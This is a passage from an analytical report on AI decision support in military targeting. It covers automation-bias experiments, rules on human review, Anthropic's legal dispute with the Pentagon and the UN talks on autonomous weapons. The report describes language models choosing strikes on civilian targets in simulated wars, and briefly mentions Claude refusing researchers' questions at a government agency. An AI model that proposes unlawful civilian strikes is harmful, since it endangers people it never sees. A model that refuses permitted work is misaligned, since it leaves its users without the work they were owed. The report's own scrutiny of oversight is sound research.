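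In their West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion, or too little trust in a machine. But the totals match all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Many of these "rejections" may therefore be people who were already right and had nothing to change. The cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting the description itself, and companies that sell targeting software write their own descriptions of it.

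The study also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not warn them. Officials described this kind of mistake at Minab, where staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

The closest match to real targeting comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. It found aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier posted on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software,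 and that the gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers call it a single study with clear limitations.

The result is evidence against the idea that officers approve whatever the machine proposes, but it doesn't show that they judge the proposals well. A reviewer who rejected a tenth of proposals at random would also look wary of the software and would catch very few mistakes. The researchers found that with more detailed information, people became about as willing to approve the software's proposals as the human ones. This is an improvement only if the additional approvals were correct.

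### Do trained people do better?

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing tasks close to their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

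Specialists can follow wrong AI suggestions even with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. On those twelve, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

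Armies come to trust targeting software when its early results are good, as the Israeli army did after its sample check of Lavender. Such results are a sensible reason to use a system, but they also make its next mistake harder to notice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

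Advice can change what people think is right, as well as what they think is true. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a robot or a human, in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

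Some of the cadets may have reconsidered after hearing a new argument, and the study had no group that answered three times without advice. But a commander who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage faces a similar choice. If the latest recommendation can move trained cadets in either direction, then whoever decides what the software recommends can considerably influence a judgement that the law leaves to the commander. Wood and colleagues raise the related concern that how decision-support software frames options can undermine careful judgement.

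None of these groups closely matches officers in a war. The online volunteers had no training, and the cadets were mostly between 19 and 23 and had no command. The Israeli personnel come closest, though they used a replica, so their decisions killed nobody. Surveys of more senior officers, such as Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), measure how much officers say they trust AI, which may differ from how they act in a war. Experience probably lowers over-trust, while fatigue, fear and a superior demanding more targets probably raise it, and nobody has measured the net effect. Kahn and colleagues add that even a well-trained officer will approve bad proposals if standard procedure is to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants.

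Human operators can trust software too much or reject it when it is right. Horowitz and Kahn write that in 2003 the Patriot air-defence system's errors in identifying aircraft, combined with crews' habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian. Training officers only to distrust software could therefore also cause deaths.

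### Language models that choose targets

A reviewer's job also depends on what the software proposes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, in 90 simulated air wars. In each war, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

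All three models attacked civilian targets, LLaMA in 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17%. LLaMA averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected death toll based on past attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose deadlier targets as the wars went on.

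Civilian strikes were less common than the percentages suggest. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so LLaMA picked a civilian target about once in every 73 choices and Gemini once in 280. Either rate would still be disastrous in a real war. But half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Newer models have replaced all three, and a military would adapt a model before using it. The finding most likely to last is that models differ in how often they propose unlawful actions, so that rate depends partly on which model a military chooses.

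The benchmark measures whether a model will choose a target openly labelled as a refugee camp. A human reviewer would probably catch that. The school at Minab was labelled as a naval base, so a model that never proposed attacking a school could still have proposed attacking it. The models also chose 15 to 17 dual-use targets per simulation. Those strikes would be harder to review than strikes on civilian targets, because attacking a power station, for example, can be lawful or unlawful depending on who uses the electricity and how many people would die without it.

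### How a lower error rate can mean more wrongful strikes

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60 of the wrong ones, and a hurried reviewer catches 10. An older, slower process without the software proposes only 100 targets, of which 15 are wrong, and nobody catches any. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that reviewers never reject a correct target.

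| Process | Targets proposed | Wrong proposals | Caught | Wrongful strikes | Share of strikes that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, careful reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Software, hurried reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Slower process, no errors caught | 100 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15% |

The slower process has the highest error rate but the fewest wrongful strikes. The careful reviewer would have to catch 85 of the 100 errors, instead of 60, to reduce the software's wrongful strikes to 15. A spokesman could truthfully say that AI made targeting more accurate, even though it more than doubled the number of people attacked by mistake.

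A defender of the software would point out that it also found 900 correct targets, while the slower process found 85. To strike 900 correct targets at the slower process's error rate, the army would make about 159 wrongful strikes. The software therefore reduces deaths if the army would have attacked all 900 anyway, but adds to them if the army attacks those targets only because the software listed them. Which is true depends on what commanders would have done with a shorter list, and error rates don't measure that.

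Better targeting software might help less than its designers expect, because reviewers become less careful as it improves. Suppose the software proposes 100 wrong targets and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 40 get through. If an upgrade halves the errors to 50, but the reviewer sees fewer errors and starts to catch only 20%, 40 wrong targets still get through.

### What the rules require

The main American policy on machines and lethal force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, which Kahn and colleagues still cited as national policy in May 2026, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must review most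 new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often describe it that way.

According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive also doesn't cover software such as Maven, because it applies to weapons and not to programs that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds and ranks possible targets for its operator. But when the same ranking software runs on a separate screen at headquarters, it isn't part of a weapon, so the directive doesn't require anyone to review it.

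There is a reason for the gap. Rules on autonomous weapons exist because people fear that no human will decide, and with decision support a human does decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think officials have neglected these systems because they wrongly presume that this keeps people in control. The presumption also gives a military a cheap way to avoid stricter rules, which is to add a button. A weapon that selects and attacks on its own needs a senior review. If an operator has to press "approve" first, it may not, even if the operator has ten seconds and no evidence. (The UN talks on autonomous weapons have the same difficulty with definitions.)

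The law of war applies whatever technology is used. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a commander can't transfer that duty to a program. But the protocol sets no minimum review time or number of sources. It requires what is feasible, and an attacker may claim that its own time limit made further checks impossible.

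Lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), by the Utrecht law professor Jessica Dorsey, examines how this standard applies to AI decision support. A commander who accepts a software estimate of four civilian deaths may look reasonable if the software has usually been right, but the estimate doesn't show whether four deaths would be excessive. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), traces armies' reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War and argues that relying too much on computer models can displace the judgement that proportionality requires.

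The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, treats the two kinds of system separately. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. It hasn't asked for a similar ban on decision support. Its position there is that software may inform the people who must make legal judgements but must not replace them, and that they need enough time and understanding to make those judgements. (Dorsey's 2026 article appeared in the International Review of the Red Cross, but the views in it are her own.)

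One international text does cover decision support: a US-led political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should reduce automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI. It isn't binding, and it relies on training alone, which wouldn't have given the reviewers at Minab a newer photograph.

### What would make approval real

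Enough time to review each target is the easiest requirement to state and the first to be dropped in a war. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on pilots who supervise drones, gives the example of a pilot who rushes through a rapidly produced target list and overlooks a civilian aircraft on it. If time runs out before the reviewer has finished, the software should by default remove the target from the list until someone can review it properly.

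Reviewers also need evidence that the software hasn't already processed, such as the original message, a recent photograph or a call to someone who speaks the dialect. Imagine again that 100 proposals are wrong, and that each of two reviewers catches 60% of errors. The first misses 40, and the second should catch about 24 of those if they work from separate evidence, leaving 16, but may catch none if they both read the same faulty file.

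Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves before they see the machine's recommendation, which reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This is worth trying, but the volunteers in their own study recorded an answer before the robot spoke and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets, who could check the aircraft against a guide, seldom followed wrong advice. The two groups differed in other ways too, but people can probably defend a first opinion much more easily when they have something to check it against.

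A reviewer must also be able to reject a target in practice. Formal authority is not enough if a refusal needs a written justification and an approval needs only a click, or if superiors count the targets that each officer produces. An army could make the two decisions equally easy, and send disputed targets to someone who has no quota to meet. It should also let a junior analyst put a target on hold until someone resolves the doubt. Some legitimate targets will escape as a result, and an army that won't accept this places little value on its approval step.

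Finally, a military would need to record every refusal and the reason for it. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. Airports test their screeners by sometimes inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. A military could likewise put known false targets into its review queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from ever reaching a weapon, and count how many its reviewers reject.

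## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the company's model Claude was running inside Maven when the war with Iran began. If the critics are right that worry about extinction makes people overlook military targeting, it should have done so at Anthropic.

### From partnership to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would supply Claude for government intelligence and defence work, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Palantir makes Maven, so Claude was probably added to Maven through this partnership. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military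 also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The dispute began in autumn 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" in a memo ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

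Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the military. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were contradictory, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

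Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The attack on Iran began the following morning.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the refused purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides how the Pentagon may use Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department.

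Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, now describes a wider disagreement. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That doesn't match Lin's finding that only two restrictions were still in dispute. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial policy, which forbids designing weapons and could apply to a defence contractor buying the standard product.

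### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
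| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access Claude once the military had installed it, which the government later dropped. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a hearing before acting, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains.

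The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it deferred to him on national security. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes two pieces of evidence that the majority accepted: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon argued that people might die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation.

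The first piece of evidence is weak if the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second piece is more awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei wrote in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic may have been answering a hypothetical question, but an officer who hears that an operation might break the supplier's terms has some reason to wonder what the supplier will do when the operation starts.

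The defeat in Washington matters more in practice because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models remain exposed. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

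Michael also said in November that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". If he is right, Maven continues without Claude, and Anthropic's two limits no longer restrict anything the US military does in a war.

### What the limits left permitted

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both choosing and attacking targets. Because of the word "entirely", the definition excludes a system that needs an officer to press a button, however little the officer knows about the target.

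In the fictional Airwars case, Anthropic's limits would have allowed Claude to translate Christo's text message, combine his phone records with his Facebook connections, score him seven out of ten and draft the recommendation to strike. All of this would have been within the limits because an analyst confirmed the score, even though the analyst took only three minutes. The reviews of the school at Minab by four groups would also have met the requirement. Amodei's definition sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the reviewer to have any evidence besides the software's.

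Amodei said he refused full autonomy because today's models are not reliable enough and autonomous weapons lack the judgement of trained troops. Anthropic said in its complaint that it had never trained or tested Claude for such use. Amodei was open to the weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous ones "vital to the defense of democracy", thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

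This is close to asking whether a system is accurate and fit for its purpose, as Khlaaf wants AI companies to do. But Anthropic publicly asked that question only about autonomous weapons. In the same complaint, it warned that Claude can confidently give false information and may answer the same question differently when asked again. Those faults also matter when Claude summarises a target file for an officer in a hurry. Human approval makes up for them only if the officer can catch the mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed at best.

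The limit on surveillance has a similar gap. Amodei worried that AI can combine scattered records, each harmless by itself, into a complete picture of someone's life, which is how the military in the Airwars story came to suspect Christo. But Anthropic's limit protects only Americans, not foreigners whom the US might bomb, and the company's terms for the government expressly allow Claude to analyse foreign intelligence that the government has collected lawfully.

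Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the two limits it kept, and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the agreement, Anthropic might have learned about it from news reports.

### The case that concern about AI produced a limit

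The more favourable reading is that people who feared powerful AI set the most visible limit any company has put on the US military's use of it, and then kept to it at real cost. Anthropic's position, according to Lin's order, was that dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had created it. In January Amodei had published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic said in March that the government's actions had put hundreds of millions of dollars of business in doubt, and later claimed to have lost billions. (No court has tested the later figure.)

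That cost counts against the suspicion, held by some critics of extinction talk, that the company's warnings are only marketing. A company interested only in sales could have signed Hegseth's clause, especially since the Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for the two purposes.

The dispute probably also drew attention to targeting. A quarrel between a president and a famous company is much easier for the press to cover than a classified database, and the dispute was already news when the bombing of Iran began. The lawsuits then put details of the military's use of Claude into public records. Fortune (2026), reporting on the lawsuit in March, mentioned that the military was reportedly using Claude to help process targeting data in Iran, so people reading about a business dispute would also have learned about the targeting. Nobody has measured how much of that spring's coverage of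 Maven came from the dispute and how much from the war.

But the reasons Amodei gave have little to do with extinction. He cited reliability and civil liberties, which would be good reasons even for an engineer who thought superintelligence was nonsense. He does use the word "existential" in the first sentence of his February statement, but to describe the importance of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their "autocratic adversaries". He believes AI will be enormously powerful, and he sees that as a reason to give it to the US military. The same belief could therefore have led to both the limit and the contract.

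### The case that it drew the line in the wrong place

Five human-rights and technology groups gave Judge Lin the opposite interpretation in June. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) supported neither side. It objects that Anthropic and the Pentagon argue over whether Claude should ever act with full autonomy but "never address the tool's existing human cost or legality". The groups asked Lin to remind both parties that the law of war already limits what they do. They also cited a Fast Company essay from the first week of the war, whose title describes the feud as "quietly obscuring" the real fight over military AI.

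This is a version of the crowding-out claim in which concern about autonomous weapons, rather than extinction, is said to draw attention away from AI already used in targeting. Extinction is relevant only as one of the reasons Anthropic's leaders worry about AI acting alone. Someone who had never heard of superintelligence could be just as preoccupied with autonomous weapons.

Amodei's statement of 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), is good evidence for the groups' reading. He published it five days after the strike on the school at Minab. He wrote that his top priority was to make sure American forces did not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations, and he offered to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price. He repeated that full autonomy and domestic surveillance were the company's only concerns. He didn't mention civilians in Iran. Nobody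 outside the government knew then why a missile had hit the school, or whether Claude had handled the school's file. But even without knowing either, he could have asked the Pentagon how officers were checking Claude's work.

Some of the brief's other arguments go too far. The groups claim that proper legal checks would use up most of the time that AI saves, so an army can gain speed only by deciding, in effect, not to obey the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff need ten hours to gather the evidence on a target by hand and one hour to check it. If software gathers the evidence in six minutes, the whole job takes 66 minutes instead of 11 hours, and staff still spend a full hour checking. The danger is that commanders use the time saved to add targets faster than they add people to check them, but that is a staffing decision, and they could choose otherwise.

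The groups also suggest that the high rate of civilian deaths in Iran may reflect Claude's errors. They cite an early April estimate that more than 3,600 people had been killed, over 1,700 of them civilians. But, as with the toll in Gaza, no one can tell from the total how many deaths software errors caused. At Minab, the only strike in that war that outsiders can follow in any detail, the fatal error was already in the database when Maven received it.

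Their central point still holds. Both sides accepted Claude's role in choosing targets as long as a person approved them, so neither had any reason to raise it in court. Lin's ruling concerns free speech, fair procedure and procurement, and would be much the same if the Pentagon had used Claude to manage payroll instead.

Still, this may not be crowding out, because Amodei didn't overlook targeting. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses he was proud of. If he left approved targeting outside the limits because he supports it, worrying less about powerful AI wouldn't have led him to restrict it, and might even have led him to drop the two limits he did set.

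### Google, OpenAI and their staff

Google's staff opposed a much wider range of military work in 2018, before most people had heard of extinction risk from AI. Several thousand of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began by saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They wanted the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. The staff objected even to software that helped with decisions a person still made, because it could lead to deaths in the wars the US was already fighting and because of what the technology might become.

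They won for a while. Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. But Maven continued because other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had signed the extinction statement, co-wrote a post that defended the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for selling to the Pentagon.

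OpenAI also moved toward military work, and did so faster than Anthropic. Until January 2024 its policy banned "military and warfare" uses. It then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, an arms company, on defences against drones. It announced a new deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order against Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Those terms sound like Anthropic's limits, although a person can be responsible for a strike without having had time to examine it.

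Altman signed the extinction statement too, so leaders of all three companies had signed it. All three companies were willing to sell to the Pentagon, but they ended up with different military policies. A leader's signature is therefore a poor guide to which military uses a company will refuse. Competition for contracts and a belief that democracies should win the AI race explain the general drift toward military work at least as well as concern about extinction does.

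Employees at AI companies have also objected to some military uses of AI. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees at Google DeepMind, a laboratory known for worrying about superintelligence, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, citing reports about its business with the Israeli military. In late February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March, which is listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

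The February letter is narrower on weapons than the 2018 letter. Google staff in 2018 rejected Maven itself, while the 2026 signers adopted Anthropic's two limits, which allowed Maven. They objected to a future weapon and to surveillance that could begin at any time, but not to killing with human approval. That fits the second reading, but a simpler explanation is that people who write to support a company under attack usually defend the position it has taken, and a broader demand would have lost signatures. The signers also wrote before the bombing of Iran, so they can't have been ignoring Minab.

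### What could settle it

Much of the evidence needed to decide between the two readings already exists. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language between 4 December and 4 March, and the government put them into the court record. If either man raised review times, civilian casualties or the checking of target lists, the emails should show what came of it. If Anthropic gave up a draft clause on approved targeting to save the one on autonomous weapons, that would be about the best possible evidence of crowding out. If Michael rejected a proposal on targeting, that would instead show that the Pentagon kept the issue out of the contract. Lin's summary of the exchange mentions only the two uses Anthropic refused, which suggests but doesn't prove that nobody brought up targeting.

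The restrictions that Anthropic agreed to drop are relevant for the same reason. If one of them limited targeting, then people who worry about powerful AI had written such a limit and the Pentagon made them remove it, which would favour the first reading.

Anthropic's internal records could show who chose the two limits and why. The limits may have come from people who study how models behave when they act alone, and who never considered a tired officer approving targets from a list. Concern about future AI might have caused that neglect. Or the company may have discussed human-approved targeting and decided that it was acceptable, in which case critics can attack the decision without arguing that concern about future AI drew attention away from current uses.

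Future contracts will be another test. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, told the appeals court in October that no company can keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic lost its military business after asking for very little. A supplier that wanted a minimum review time for every target, or a right to inspect how officers used its model, would be asking for much more.

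Warnings about powerful AI may make this worse. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court in November to leave the ruling alone, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. A company that calls its technology dangerous gives the government an argument for taking control of it, and the Pentagon is the part of the government that wants to use it in war.

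## Military exemptions in AI law and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's limits applied to one company, and only while it had a contract. A law could bind every supplier and every army, but the governments that wrote the first general rules on AI mostly exempted their own armed forces. Several of these rules came soon after the extinction warnings of 2023, so critics could take the exemptions as evidence that concern about extinction drew attention away from military AI. Whether they are right depends partly on when officials decided on the exemptions and what reason they gave.

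| Measure | When officials left the military out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | First draft, April 2021 | Defence belongs to member states and international law |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | The organisation's statute, 1949 | National defence is outside its remit |
| Bletchley AI Safety Summit (2023) | Summit plans, 2023 | The summit was about the most capable models |
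| AI safety institutes (from 2023) | Founding remits, November 2023 | Their job is to test advanced models |
| International AI Safety Report (from 2024) | Commissioned at Bletchley, November 2023 | General-purpose AI has advanced fastest, and its risks are less well understood |

### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission left military AI out of the policy paper it published in 2020, before drafting the Act, and exempted it in the first draft in April 2021. EU governments added national security to the exemption in their version in December 2022. The extinction statement came out in May 2023, so it can't have caused any of these decisions.

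Lawmakers exempted military AI from the EU AI Act because the EU treaties make national security each member state's own responsibility and set separate procedures for defence policy. The Act's preamble also states that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. The Act forbids police to use only a profile of a person's characteristics to predict that they will commit a crime, but it does not forbid an army to score people in much the same way to decide whom to bomb.

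The European Parliament never asked to bring military AI under the Act, so the Act would not have covered an army's target list even if Parliament had won the whole argument about national security. Lawmakers might still have narrowed the exemption in 2023 if they had been less busy with powerful AI. The final negotiations that December dealt with new rules for the largest general-purpose models, a subject missing from the 2021 draft. In the same negotiations, Parliament accepted the governments' wording on national security, possibly in exchange for the rules on models.

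The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its convention on AI in May 2024. The wording of the convention's exemption for national defence comes from the organisation's founding statute, which put defence outside its remit in 1949, rather than from the 2023 warnings about AI extinction risk.

### Bletchley and the bodies that came out of it

The three later measures have no military exemption, but they leave out most targeting software because they deal with general-purpose models. Concern about extinction did help determine that focus. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit a week after the extinction statement. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed there on 1 November 2023 concerns the misuse of advanced models and the loss of control over them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and doesn't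 mention armed forces.

The British and American governments placed their AI safety institutes under civilian departments. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and had it work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, but nobody has asked it to inspect how British officers approve targets. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers only AI that can do many kinds of task. That excludes a single-purpose program like Lavender, whoever uses it, although the report could cover Claude inside Maven.

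The critics are right that fear of advanced AI shaped the Bletchley summit's agenda. To show that this drew attention away from military targeting, they would also have to show that ministers would otherwise have discussed it. Without the warnings, Sunak might well have held no summit. The same governments were also dealing with military AI elsewhere, in two cases on the day the summit opened. In London, US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that about 30 more countries had joined the US declaration on military AI. In New York, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. Newspapers may have given Bletchley far more space than that vote, but this would mean that military AI lost news coverage, not that governments did less work on rules for it.

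A later summit, held in Paris in February 2025, gives a rough idea of what happens when extinction risk gets less time. The French hosts put investment and public benefit ahead of catastrophic risk, and the freed time went mostly to economic subjects. The main declaration still contained nothing on how armed forces choose targets, though a smaller group of countries signed a separate text on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

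The UN General Assembly also treats military and civilian AI separately. In March 2024 it adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that covers only non-military systems. By then, diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in a separate forum for ten years.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and lasers. In 2013 its members asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and the first took place the next year. The talks arose as armies made more use of drones for targeted killing and people feared that new technology would allow such killings without human oversight, according to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support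 Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a report for the Swedish peace-research institute SIPRI. In 2016 the members set up a formal group of government experts.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. At their review conference in December 2021, they failed to agree to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributes the failure to Russia, the US and other countries. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, and the American delegation preferred a non-binding text. Campaigners called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing states go ahead on their own, as they largely had with anti-personnel mines.

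In November 2023 the members told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, but did not say whether the instrument should be binding. The campaign group's article *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized this as far from negotiating an actual outcome. The experts met formally for 30 days over the next three years.

Meanwhile, states that wanted a treaty turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. In 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states supported a resolution asking the experts to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, after the experts had finished, 163 supported one that called on states to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Almost exactly the same number had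 voted for the first resolution in 2023. The states in the majority were now asking for more, but three years of campaigning and two wars with AI-assisted targeting hadn't visibly increased their number, which had little room to grow.

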